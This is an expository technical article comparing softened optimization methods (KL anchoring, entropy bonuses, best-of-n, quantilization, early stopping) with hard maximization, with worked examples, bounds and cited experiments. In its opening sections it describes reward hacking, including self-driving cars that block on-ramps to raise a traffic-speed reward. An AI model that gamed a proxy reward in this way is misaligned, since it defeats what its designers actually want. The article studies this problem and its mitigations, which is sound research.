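# When softened or regularized optimization outperforms hard maximization

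## What is being compared, and what counts as doing better?

Optimization means searching a set of options for those that score best on an objective, which is a rule that assigns each option a number. In its plainest form, the search returns the highest-scoring option it can find. Machine learning developers often deliberately settle for a lower score. They may reward a system for keeping some randomness in its choices, penalize it for moving away from a trusted starting point, end training while the score is still rising, or have it choose at random among several good candidates. The score seldom measures exactly what anyone wanted, and training seldom finds the best option anyway, so giving up some of the score can make the finished system better or worse.

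*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a thermostat that reads the room temperature, turns a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action at each temperature, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". A policy can also be random, assigning a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the temperature reading, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the model itself.

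The thermostat's reward is simple because a thermometer can supply it, but no instrument can measure whether an answer is helpful. Developers therefore collect human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. That learned reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true performance, which is how well the system does what its designers want. A system can score well on the proxy and still perform badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes self-driving cars that were rewarded for the average speed of traffic and learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway flowing freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as a sum, U* = U + I, where U* is true performance, U is the explicit reward given to the system, and I is everything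 the designer cares about but left out of that reward.

With nearly every proxy, a change in policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all random policies, this can hold for two reward functions only if one of them is constant. The result guarantees only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether the policy a developer ends up with does good or harm.

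Hard maximization means choosing whatever scores highest on the objective, with no added term or limit. Softened optimization is a convenient name for the alternatives, two of which add a term to the objective.

### Entropy, KL divergence and the anchored policy

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a policy π over options y it is

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

A policy's entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same option and reaches its maximum, log k, when the policy chooses evenly among k options. Entropy regularization adds β times this entropy to the expected reward. The weight β is the regularization strength, and setting it to zero recovers hard maximization.

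KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one policy has moved from another. Write ρ for the reference policy, the starting or trusted policy. Then

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/ρ(y)].

This quantity is the average logarithm of the ratio between an option's probability under π and its probability under ρ, with options weighted by how often π picks them. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π ever picks something that ρ never would. Swapping the two policies generally changes the result. As Lambert notes, this version heavily penalizes a new policy that puts substantial probability where the reference put little.

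KL anchoring subtracts the divergence from the expected reward:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖ρ).

A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small β leaves it free to pursue the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Penalizing the divergence and capping it are two forms of the same optimization problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence to point out that anchoring shrinks the set of policies within reach, but the proxy is as imperfect inside that smaller set as outside it.

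The best policy under J has an exact form, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Define a candidate by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, and dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Solve this for log ρ(y), put the result into J, and the reward terms cancel. What remains is

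J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only maximizer, and the maximum is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in much the same way and traces its history: statistical physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists reached it in the 2000s, and researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently.

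Dymetman also shows that entropy regularization is KL anchoring to a uniform reference policy. If the reference policy ρ is uniform over k options, then KL(π‖ρ) = log k − H(π), so J becomes the expected reward plus βH(π), minus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

### Three options

Suppose a reference policy picks A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.8, each extra point of score multiplies an option's weight by exp(1/0.8), or about 3.49. The weights become 0.90, 0.314 and 0.122. Dividing each by their sum, 1.336, gives probabilities of 67.4% for A, 23.5% for B and 9.1% for C.

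If the scores are exact, this policy earns 0.42 on average where hard maximization earns 2, so softening loses about four fifths of the available value. Now suppose the proxy is wrong only about C, which is really worth −1. Hard maximization still picks C every time and earns −1, while the soft policy earns 0.14 on average. The same calculation at other strengths gives the following results.

| β | A | B | C | Average if the scores are exact | Average if C is worth −1 |
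|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy alone | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 67.4% | 23.5% | 9.1% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% | 1.62 | −0.47 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 (hard maximization) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | −1 |

At β = 0.1, softened optimization does about as well as hard maximization whether the scores are right or wrong, because a one-point lead multiplies the weight by about 22,000, which far outweighs a reference probability of 1%. General bounds on how much softening loses when the scores are right come later.

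The true average, in the last column, rises to a peak of 0.144 at β = 0.82 and then falls. Just below that β, overoptimization begins, meaning that the proxy score still climbs while true performance drops. Even the peak is far below the 1 that anyone who knew the true values would earn by picking B. In this example, anchoring avoids a disaster but has very little other benefit.

With a uniform reference policy, softening achieves even less. Entropy regularization at β = 0.8 picks C 73% of the time, earning 1.67 if the scores are exact and −0.52 if C is bad. If C is bad, no value of β earns more than zero, which is what picking at random among the three would earn. Randomness alone therefore gave no protection. The anchored policy had some because C was rare under its reference policy, as it would be if the reference imitated people who had reason to avoid C.

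### Stopping early and choosing among candidates

Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged and ends training while the score on it is still improving. Developers usually do this because of the pattern in the last column of the table. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes that pattern for language models trained on a learned reward, where continued optimization first raises the true reward and then lowers it. A run that starts from the reference policy moves, loosely speaking, down such a table, and the developer has to guess which row to stop at.

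The remaining methods need no further training. Best-of-n draws n candidates from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so n sets how hard it optimizes. With one candidate it is the same as the reference policy, and with a very large n it comes close to hard maximization over everything the reference might produce. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also draws n candidates but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the candidate's proxy score and λ is a temperature. As λ goes to zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows it approaches an even draw among the candidates, which is the same as sampling from the reference policy.

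For a fixed λ, soft best-of-n converges to the anchored policy π* with β = λ as the number of candidates n grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the remaining KL divergence by sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. Getting this bound under 0.1 takes fourteen candidates at λ = 0.5 and about 55,000 at λ = 0.1. The bound may be loose in a given case, but it suggests why sampling can replace gentle anchored training with little compute but is a poor substitute for aggressive training.

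A quantilizer also chooses at random. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks the options by expected utility and picks from the top fraction q, weighting them by the reference policy's own probabilities. In Carey's formal version, a quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the reference policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a hard maximizer over the options the reference policy would ever choose. It never picks any option more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, so if that policy's actions carry some expected harm that the utility function omits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can cause at most ten times that expected harm. Taylor offered this as a safety proposal, a form of mild optimization, and it is disputed whether the other softened methods also count as mild.

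In the three-option example with C worth −1, the anchored policy earns 0.14 at its best setting, and best-of-n earns 0.52 at its best setting of seventeen candidates. The quantilizer does best at q = 0.1, where it picks B nine times in ten and C once in ten, and earns 0.80. These results don't establish a general ranking of the methods, because the example happens to suit the quantilizer, with the top tenth ending exactly between A and B. But the quantilizer beats the best anchored policy at any q from 0.03 to 0.5, so its advantage over that policy isn't only luck.

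The methods use different information from the proxy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) observes that best-of-n and the anchored policy both re-weight the reference policy by an increasing function of the reward. For the anchored policy, that function is the exponential of the score. For best-of-n with continuous scores and no ties, the weight is n times the (n−1)th power of the option's rank, where rank is the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher. Best-of-n therefore uses only the order of the scores, as does a quantilizer. If the proxy had given C a score of 20 instead of 2, neither would have behaved differently, but the anchored policy at β = 0.8 would have picked C almost every time.

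### The standard of comparison

Judging each method by the objective it optimizes would settle the comparison by definition, because π* is the best possible policy under J whether or not it is useful. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), a study of how fast an algorithm can learn the anchored policy by trial and error, warns that an algorithm with a very small cumulative shortfall on the regularized objective may still fall short of the best achievable ordinary reward. In the example, the policy at β = 0.8 has no shortfall on its own objective, but it collects a reward of 0.42 out of a possible 2.

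Another common practice, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is to compare methods at equal KL divergence, with the aim of getting the most reward for the least divergence. This is a reasonable measure of efficiency, but it can mislead as a guide to true performance, as the three options show. Best-of-17 has a divergence of about 1.51 from the reference policy. An anchored policy with the same divergence (β is then about 0.42) has a higher average proxy score, 1.10 against 0.99, because the exponential form always yields the most proxy reward for a given divergence. But when C is worth −1, the anchored policy's true average is −0.07, while that of best-of-17 is 0.52.

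One method does better than another if its true performance at deployment is higher when both are well tuned. Researchers judge true performance against different baselines. *Correlated Proxies* sensibly uses the reference policy's true reward, since the designer might as well have kept that policy if optimizing the proxy does worse. Others measure the distance from an optimal policy or report how a random policy performs. In the example, the soft policy scores 0.14, above the reference policy's 0.08 but far below the optimal policy's score. The most important comparison here is with hard maximization of the same proxy, but a method that beats it can still do worse than no optimization.

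A softened method whose β is tuned perfectly on true performance can never do worse than hard maximization of the same objective, because the developer can always set β to zero. The interesting questions are how often the best β is above zero, how much it gains, and how a developer could find it. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (Lakhani and Pienaar, 2025) describes how practitioners in supervised learning try several strengths and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. In reinforcement learning, practitioners typically set the weight of a penalty by rules of thumb, grid search or copying values from earlier studies. Tuning β on the proxy doesn't work, because lowering β always raises the anchored policy's average proxy score, so β = 0 always scores best. The developer needs a measurement closer to the truth than the proxy is. A comparison is unfair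 if it uses such a measurement to tune the softened method but leaves hard maximization on its default settings.

### Soft training and soft deployment

A system can learn with a soft policy and then use a hard one. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced an algorithm that became standard for simulated robots. It trains a random policy on reward plus entropy. For evaluation, the robot took the mean of the policy's action distribution instead of sampling from it as in training. On a simulated walking task, this generally brought a higher return than sampling. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the same algorithm and also sets the spread of the actions to zero at evaluation, because this tends to perform better.

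The exponential formula explains most of this. Under a uniform reference policy the likeliest option is always the one with the highest score, whatever β may be. Taking the likeliest option therefore recovers hard maximization exactly, and with it whatever hard maximization costs when the score is wrong. (In tasks with many steps the match is only rough, because the entropy term also changes which actions the policy learns to value. *Soft Actor-Critic* cautions that the mean action need not be the best one for return.)

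An anchored policy behaves differently when a developer hardens it by making it always pick its most likely option. At β = 0.8 that option is A, which earns nothing, so the hardened policy does worse than the reference. When β is below about 0.44, the most likely option is C. B is not the most likely option at any β, although it is the right choice if C is bad. The soft policy earned its 0.14 only because it sometimes picked B by chance.

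Early stopping softens optimization only during training. Best-of-n, soft best-of-n and quantilization can be applied to a trained model, and they soften the choices it makes in use. An experiment that trains with an entropy bonus and then evaluates the mean action therefore measures how the bonus affects learning, but not how random choice affects a deployed system, because the system it evaluates no longer chooses at random.

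## How much does softening lose when the objective is right?

Suppose the score measures exactly what the designers want. Any reward that a softened method gives up is then a real loss, and for KL anchoring a short argument limits its size. Write R(π) for the average reward of a policy π, π* for the anchored optimum as before, and π_best for a policy that earns the most reward possible. Then

R(π*) ≥ J(π*) ≥ J(π_best) = R(π_best) − β KL(π_best‖ρ).

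R(π*) is at least J(π*) because J subtracts a penalty that is never negative, and J(π*) is at least J(π_best) because π* maximizes J. Rearranging gives

R(π_best) − R(π*) ≤ β KL(π_best‖ρ).

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give this proof for tasks with many steps and note that it uses no property of the reward. If one action is best and the reference picks it with probability p, π_best always picks that action. The divergence of π_best from the reference is then log(1/p), so the loss is at most β log(1/p). Because this bound grows logarithmically in 1/p, making the best action a thousand times rarer under the reference adds only about 6.9β.

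The strength β is in the same units as the reward. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten to leave the policy unchanged, so whether a value of β is small depends on the scale of the rewards.

The bound can be very loose. In the three-option example, where the best option C had a reference probability of 1%, the bound on the loss is 3.68 at β = 0.8, more than the 2 points available. At β = 0.1 the bound is 0.46, but the actual loss is about 0.0004. The actual loss falls much faster than β because an inferior option's probability, relative to the best one's, is proportional to exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward.

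### Many steps

In tasks with many steps, developers usually discount the future: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value, with γ a little below 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. Under entropy regularization the reference policy is uniform, so with k actions the divergence at each step is at most log k. Summing over the discounted steps gives

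loss ≤ β log k / (1−γ).

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, bases the guarantee on the fact that entropy never exceeds log k. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) restates a more general 2019 result by Geist and colleagues that covers other bounded regularizers. For tasks that end after H steps, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives the corresponding bound, βH log k.

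With four actions, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the bound is 1.39. This is small in a task with a reward of 1 at every step, where the total is 100. In a task with a single reward of 1 on completion, the bound exceeds the entire reward, because even a small bonus at each step can add up to more than 1.

Müller and Cayci improve on the linear bound when β is small by proving that the loss shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the least discounted reward that a single suboptimal action can lose. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to a power of 1/β. But with four actions, γ = 0.99, one best action in each state and Δ = 1, the exponent of that power is about 139, and the power times the exponential stays above one until β falls to about 0.001. By then the linear bound already limits the loss to about 0.15. The exponential rate therefore describes very weak regularization and gives a developer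 little assurance at ordinary settings.

### A task that the reference solves 1% of the time

Pass/fail tasks allow an exact answer. Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and the reference policy passes with probability p. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the anchored policy's pass rate:

pass rate = p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)).

In other words, anchored optimization multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). The formula gives these pass rates for three reference policies:

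| β | Reference passes 10% | Reference passes 1% | Reference passes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

When the reference policy's pass rate p is 1%, anchoring at β = 0.1 loses almost nothing and anchoring at β = 0.5 loses nearly everything. The change happens around β = 1/log(1/p), where the odds multiplier equals 1/p and the pass rate is almost exactly one half. The general bound β log(1/p) also reaches 1 at this point, so it stops being informative just as the actual loss becomes severe. The turning point is at β = 0.22 for a reference that passes 1% of the time and at 0.07 for one that passes once in a million tries, so a reference ten thousand times worse needs a β only about three times smaller to reach the same pass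 rate.

Dymetman concludes that β is a poor setting to hold fixed across experiments, since the same β gives different pass rates for strong and weak references. A target of 90% passes needs β = 0.45 if the reference passes half the time, 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time and, by the same formula, 0.15 at 1%. He suggests choosing the target pass rate instead. A developer can then estimate the reference's pass rate, p, from a batch of samples and solve for β.

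If the reference again passes 1% of the time, a quantilizer passes with probability min(1, 0.01/q), because passing answers fill the top 1% of the reference's output. It always passes at q = 0.01, but only 10% of the time at q = 0.1. This loss follows directly from its safety guarantee. At q = 0.1, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference, so the pass rate can't exceed 10%. Best-of-100 passes about 63% of the time, since all hundred draws fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Best-of-n needs about 540 draws to match the pass rate of anchoring at β = 0.1.

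### What is left as β goes to zero

When β is exactly zero, many policies are equally good at a pass/fail task. A policy that always gives one correct answer earns the same reward as a policy that gives a thousand different correct answers. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks toward zero, the anchored policy converges to a specific one of these, which he calls the filtered model. It is the reference policy with its failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one. Of all the policies that always pass, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. If the reference passes 1% of the time, that divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

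The proof is short. The anchored policy gives a passing answer y the probability

ρ(y) / (p + (1−p) e^(−1/β)),

which tends to ρ(y)/p as β goes to zero, while the probability of each failing answer tends to zero. So when the objective is right and training can reach any policy, a very weak anchor keeps the reference's variety among correct answers at almost no cost in reward.

In practice, training can only reach policies that the model can represent, and with this limit Dymetman's argument counts against weak anchors. In his example, there are 27 possible sequences of three symbols, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The trained policy could choose the third symbol based only on the second, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just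 one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six passing sequences, which had almost no probability after training.

The pass rate rose to nearly 100% throughout, so nothing was lost as measured by the reward alone. Dymetman suggests that the mechanism explains why the outputs of language models trained on verifiable rewards become less varied, but he calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

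When there are many steps, Müller and Cayci show that the anchored policy converges to the optimal policy with the least total divergence from the reference, counted over all the states it visits. For example, two doors might lead to equally large prizes, with a reference policy that picks each door half the time. Behind the left door, half of the reference's actions win the prize, but behind the right door only 1% do. Filtering the reference to keep only optimal actions at each state would leave the doors at 50/50. The limiting policy instead picks the left door 98% of the time (ignoring discounting), because winning there requires a smaller departure from the reference.

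*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the two policies generally differ. It recovers the state-by-state version by computing the value of each action with a very small β and then choosing among actions with a larger β. Both values of β go to zero, as does the ratio of the smaller to the larger.

### When an entropy bonus reverses a choice

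The tilt towards easy states is harmless in the two-door example because both prizes are equal. When rewards differ, the tilt at a positive β can outweigh the difference. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) construct a small task where this happens in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*.

The system first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad state. It then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, it earns 1 if the second number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it earns −1 whatever it picks. A system that can reliably pick a number that close to zero should go to the good state and earn 1.

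The entropy weight in this task is β = 1. The value of a state under entropy regularization, its soft value, is the average reward plus β times the entropy of the best soft policy there. For a continuous range of actions it equals

β log ∫ exp(r(a)/β) da.

In the good state, only the winning band contributes noticeably to the soft value. The band has width 0.2, so the soft value is 1 + log 0.2, or about −0.61. In the bad state, the whole range contributes. It has width 2, so the soft value is −1 + log 2, or about −0.31. Discounting by 0.99 gives −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one. The bad state therefore has the higher soft value, although its attainable return is −1 and the good state's is +1.

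The good state's reward is higher by 2, but the bad state has ten times as much room for random choice. At β = 1 this gives the bad state an advantage of log 10, or about 2.3, so it ranks higher under the softened objective. With these rewards, the good state ranks higher once β is below about 0.87.

The exact soft policy would choose the bad state about 57% of the time, because its probabilities follow the soft values. Soft Actor-Critic, the entropy-regularized algorithm described earlier, did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained it. Its policy was a bell-shaped distribution with a single peak, which settled in the middle of the wrong half and sent almost every attempt to the bad state. PPO, a widely used training algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus, learned the right choice. Switching off the randomness after training would not have helped Soft Actor-Critic here, because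 the mean action itself leads to the bad state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any positive β, however small, some reward for the bad state produces the same reversal. In a single choice like this one, though, a weak bonus can reverse only a small difference in reward. At β = 0.1, with the good state unchanged, the reversal occurs only if the bad state's reward is within about 0.23 of the good state's.

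Their general theorem shows that even this reassurance fails for continuous actions. The construction works for any state in any task. Between that state and each state that can follow it, the construction inserts an intermediate state where one range of actions continues as before and another ends the attempt. Adjusting the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending can give the intermediate state any soft value, and so can steer the entropy-regularized policy to any behaviour at the original state. An added reward for continuing leaves the truly optimal policy unchanged. Applied at every state, the construction yields a task in which the best entropy-regularized policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original task, while the best ordinary policy earns as much as before.

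This does not contradict the bound β log k/(1−γ), which requires a finite number of actions k. In a continuous range, the useful actions can occupy an arbitrarily small fraction p, so log(1/p) can grow without limit. The theorem shows that arbitrarily bad cases exist for any β, but not how often real tasks resemble them.

### Flying, driving and hopping

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in simulated control tasks that require precise action at a few moments. In a task where a quadrotor follows a straight path, Soft Actor-Critic learned quickly when the controller set only overall thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to set each rotor's speed separately. PPO succeeded in that harder version. PPO also did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curve and at controlling a four-legged robot. Soft Actor-Critic did better on three other tasks, including Hopper, a simulated one-legged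 robot, where its entropy bonus encouraged useful exploration.

These comparisons alone can't show that the entropy bonus is at fault, since the two algorithms differ in many other ways, including how they reuse past experience. A modified version of Soft Actor-Critic provides a closer test. It learns two sets of action values, one that counts future entropy as reward and one that doesn't. Where the two sets differ strongly over the available actions, it updates the policy using the values that exclude future entropy. In those states, the update still rewards randomness in the current choice, but no longer rewards reaching states that leave room for randomness later.

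The researchers tested the same change on Soft Q-Learning, another entropy-regularized algorithm. The table gives average scores with standard deviations. The vehicle and quadrotor scores are penalties, so closer to zero is better, and for Hopper, higher is better.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic, entropy weight 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
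| Soft Actor-Critic, automatic weight | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, modified | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-Learning | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-Learning, modified | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

The modification nearly halved the quadrotor's penalty relative to the fixed weight and made its results much more consistent. The vehicle's average penalty fell by 38%, but this improvement is less certain because results varied widely between runs. On Hopper, the modified and original versions of Soft Actor-Critic are indistinguishable given the spread between runs. Automatically tuning a single entropy weight was no substitute for the modification, since it helped the vehicle but hurt the quadrotor.

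The results support the claim that future entropy can mislead training in tasks that need precision. They don't provide a practical remedy, as the researchers concede, because comparing the two sets of values properly requires good estimates across the whole range of actions, which is unrealistic when there are many dimensions.

### Lowering β during training

If softening helps a system learn but distorts its final policy, an obvious plan is to start with a high entropy weight β and reduce it. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy-regularized optimum converges to an optimal policy of the original task as β goes to zero. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, provided that any state can be the starting state and every policy keeps visiting all the states. If several policies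 are optimal, the regularized optimum converges to the one with the most entropy. Lowering β would also undo the reversal in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem.

Zeng and colleagues study a two-level problem in which an outer program adjusts the reward and an inner system learns to maximize it. With a fixed entropy weight, their algorithm solves the regularized problem, and the upper bound on the number of samples grows as ε^(−3), where ε is the tolerated error. With a decaying weight, it solves the original problem, but the bound grows as ε^(−10). The proof makes the weight inversely proportional to the 20th root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes about a million times as many iterations. Both sample bounds are upper bounds, and a practical schedule can be much faster.

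In an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid, the outer program placed a goal and the inner system learned to walk to it. A large fixed weight kept the outer program from getting close to the best placement. A small fixed weight also did worse than a decaying one.

Müller and Cayci found that, in an idealized setting, lowering β towards zero traces the same path as unregularized training with natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of each update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. With infinitely small steps and exact gradients, a run that starts at the reference policy and maximizes plain reward for a time t arrives exactly at the anchored optimum with β = 1/t. Any advantage of a β schedule over unregularized training must therefore come from ways that real training departs from this ideal, such as noisy estimates and finite steps.

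How fast to lower β is still an open practical question. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) uses the physics of slow cooling to derive a rule that lowers β slowly while the reward varies a lot and faster once it settles. On a simulated humanoid, Soft Actor-Critic's usual automatic adjustment lowered β quickly at first, which left the policy nearly deterministic, and later had to raise it again.

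In Dymetman's three-symbol example, starting training at a small β made the policy collapse onto a few sequences, even when it could represent the filtered model exactly, because the early push towards passing answers was so strong. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

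## Does entropy regularization learn better policies?

Starting with a high entropy weight and lowering it later is worthwhile only if the weight helps a system learn. The usual argument that it does starts from the fact that reinforcement learning systems learn what an option is worth by trying it. Suppose a policy picks A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, although B is better. About 37% of the time, a batch of 100 tries will not include B (0.99^100), so training gets no evidence in B's favour. If a few lucky results for A lower B's probability to 0.01%, 99% of batches will not include it. The policy has then committed to A early and collects almost no data that could correct the mistake. An entropy bonus counteracts this by rewarding the policy for keeping B's probability up while the evidence comes in.

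Missing data is only part of the problem. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied training with exact knowledge of every reward, so that no option can go untried by bad luck. Their policy stores a number for each option, its logit, and picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of the logit. Language models choose their next token (a word or part of a word) in the same way. For a single choice, each step of plain gradient training changes an option's logit in proportion to

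π(y) [r(y) − R(π)].

The bracket is the option's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The factor in front is the option's current probability, so a rare option's logit hardly changes, however good the option is. In one of the paper's examples, three options have rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the policy picks the best one 0.1% of the time, its average reward is almost 1 below the maximum, but the gradient's length is at most 0.0015.

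Starting with a slightly higher probability on the second-best option than on the best can also send training the wrong way. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, Mei and colleagues compared two starting policies that both pick the worst option 94% of the time. One picks the best option 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it improves quickly. The other picks the best option 1% of the time and the second-best 5%. Its logit for the second-best option at first rises more than four times as fast as its logit for the best, so the policy moves towards the second-best option and has to move away from it later.

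Mei and colleagues prove that plain gradient training still reaches the best option eventually. Its shortfall after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and they prove that it can't shrink faster. With an entropy bonus of fixed strength, training converges exponentially. The proof that plain training can't be faster is essential to this comparison, because earlier researchers had credited entropy with speeding up a related method to a rate of 1/t, but others had proved the same rate for that method without entropy.

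However, the faster method converges to the softened optimum π* rather than the best policy. With two options worth 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.1, π* picks the worse option 27% of the time, an average loss of 0.027 that longer training does not remove. The slower method's loss eventually falls below 0.027. The faster method's advantage also depends on the training algorithm. Natural policy gradient removes the factor π(y), and under the idealized conditions that Müller and Cayci studied, its path without regularization passes through every softened optimum in turn.

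### Grid worlds and simulated robots

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, also removed sampling noise by using exact gradients, but in a task with many steps. Their agent started in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, with a smaller reward in a second corner and a larger reward in a third. They trained from many random starting policies, and about 25% of the runs settled on the smaller reward. When they added an entropy bonus and let it decay, none did. Without the bonus, the objective was almost flat around the failed policies, and a valley of worse policies separated them from the good solution. Adding the bonus gave the flat region a slope that training could follow.

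These failures don't contradict the convergence proof, which requires that training can begin in any state.

Ahmed and colleagues then experimented with simulated robots, setting the spread of the policy's actions directly instead of rewarding entropy. On two walking tasks, Hopper and Walker, policies with a larger spread ended with two to eight times the reward of policies with a spread of 0.1. They also tolerated larger training steps. The best learning rate at a spread of 1 was ten times the best rate at 0.1. On HalfCheetah, a running task with similar mechanics, every spread led to about the same final reward. With five runs per setting, the researchers had little power to detect small differences. They say they would have reached different conclusions about entropy if they had tested only Hopper and Walker.

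*Soft Actor-Critic* reports its largest advantages on difficult tasks. DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy and explores by adding noise to its actions, made no progress on the four-legged Ant or on a humanoid with 21 action dimensions. Soft Actor-Critic learned both. On the humanoid, its five runs gave similar results, while five runs of a deterministic variant varied widely. The variant dropped the entropy reward but also replaced the learned spread of actions with fixed noise, so the difference in consistency may not be due to entropy alone. Soft Q-Learning, which also rewards entropy, learned every task too, but more slowly and with lower final scores, so entropy doesn't fully explain Soft Actor-Critic's high scores either.

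The entropy bonus could be too strong or too weak. The researchers varied its strength by rescaling the reward, which has the same effect as changing β. When rewards were small relative to the bonus, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. When rewards were large, the policy learned quickly but became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution. The best scale differed from task to task, and in Zhang and colleagues' precision tasks even a tuned entropy weight could misdirect training.

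### Fast rates towards a softened target

Theorists have also asked how many tries an algorithm needs when it must learn the rewards as it goes. They usually measure its regret, the total gap over all rounds between the best achievable result and the algorithm's own. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that under KL anchoring, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds T, whereas an earlier bound for the same problem grew with the square root of T. Going from ten thousand rounds to a million multiplies the square root by ten but raises the logarithm by only half. The slower growth is possible because the KL term gives the objective a curved peak, near which an error in the estimated rewards adds regret of only about the square of its size.

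The regret here is the shortfall on the regularized objective J, as in the bandit results that came with a warning about ordinary reward. A short calculation shows how much that matters. In the bounds of Zhao and colleagues, getting within δ of the best J takes a number of samples proportional to 1/(βδ). If the reference policy picks the best action with probability p, a policy within δ of the best J can lose up to δ + β log(1/p) of the real reward. To keep the total loss below ε, allow half for each part, so that δ = ε/2 and β = ε/(2 log(1/p)). The number of samples is then proportional to

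4 log(1/p) / ε².

This is the usual 1/ε² dependence of unregularized learning, so the fast rate disappears when the goal is to maximize the ordinary reward. The calculation applies only to these bounds, and a sharper analysis might recover some of the advantage.

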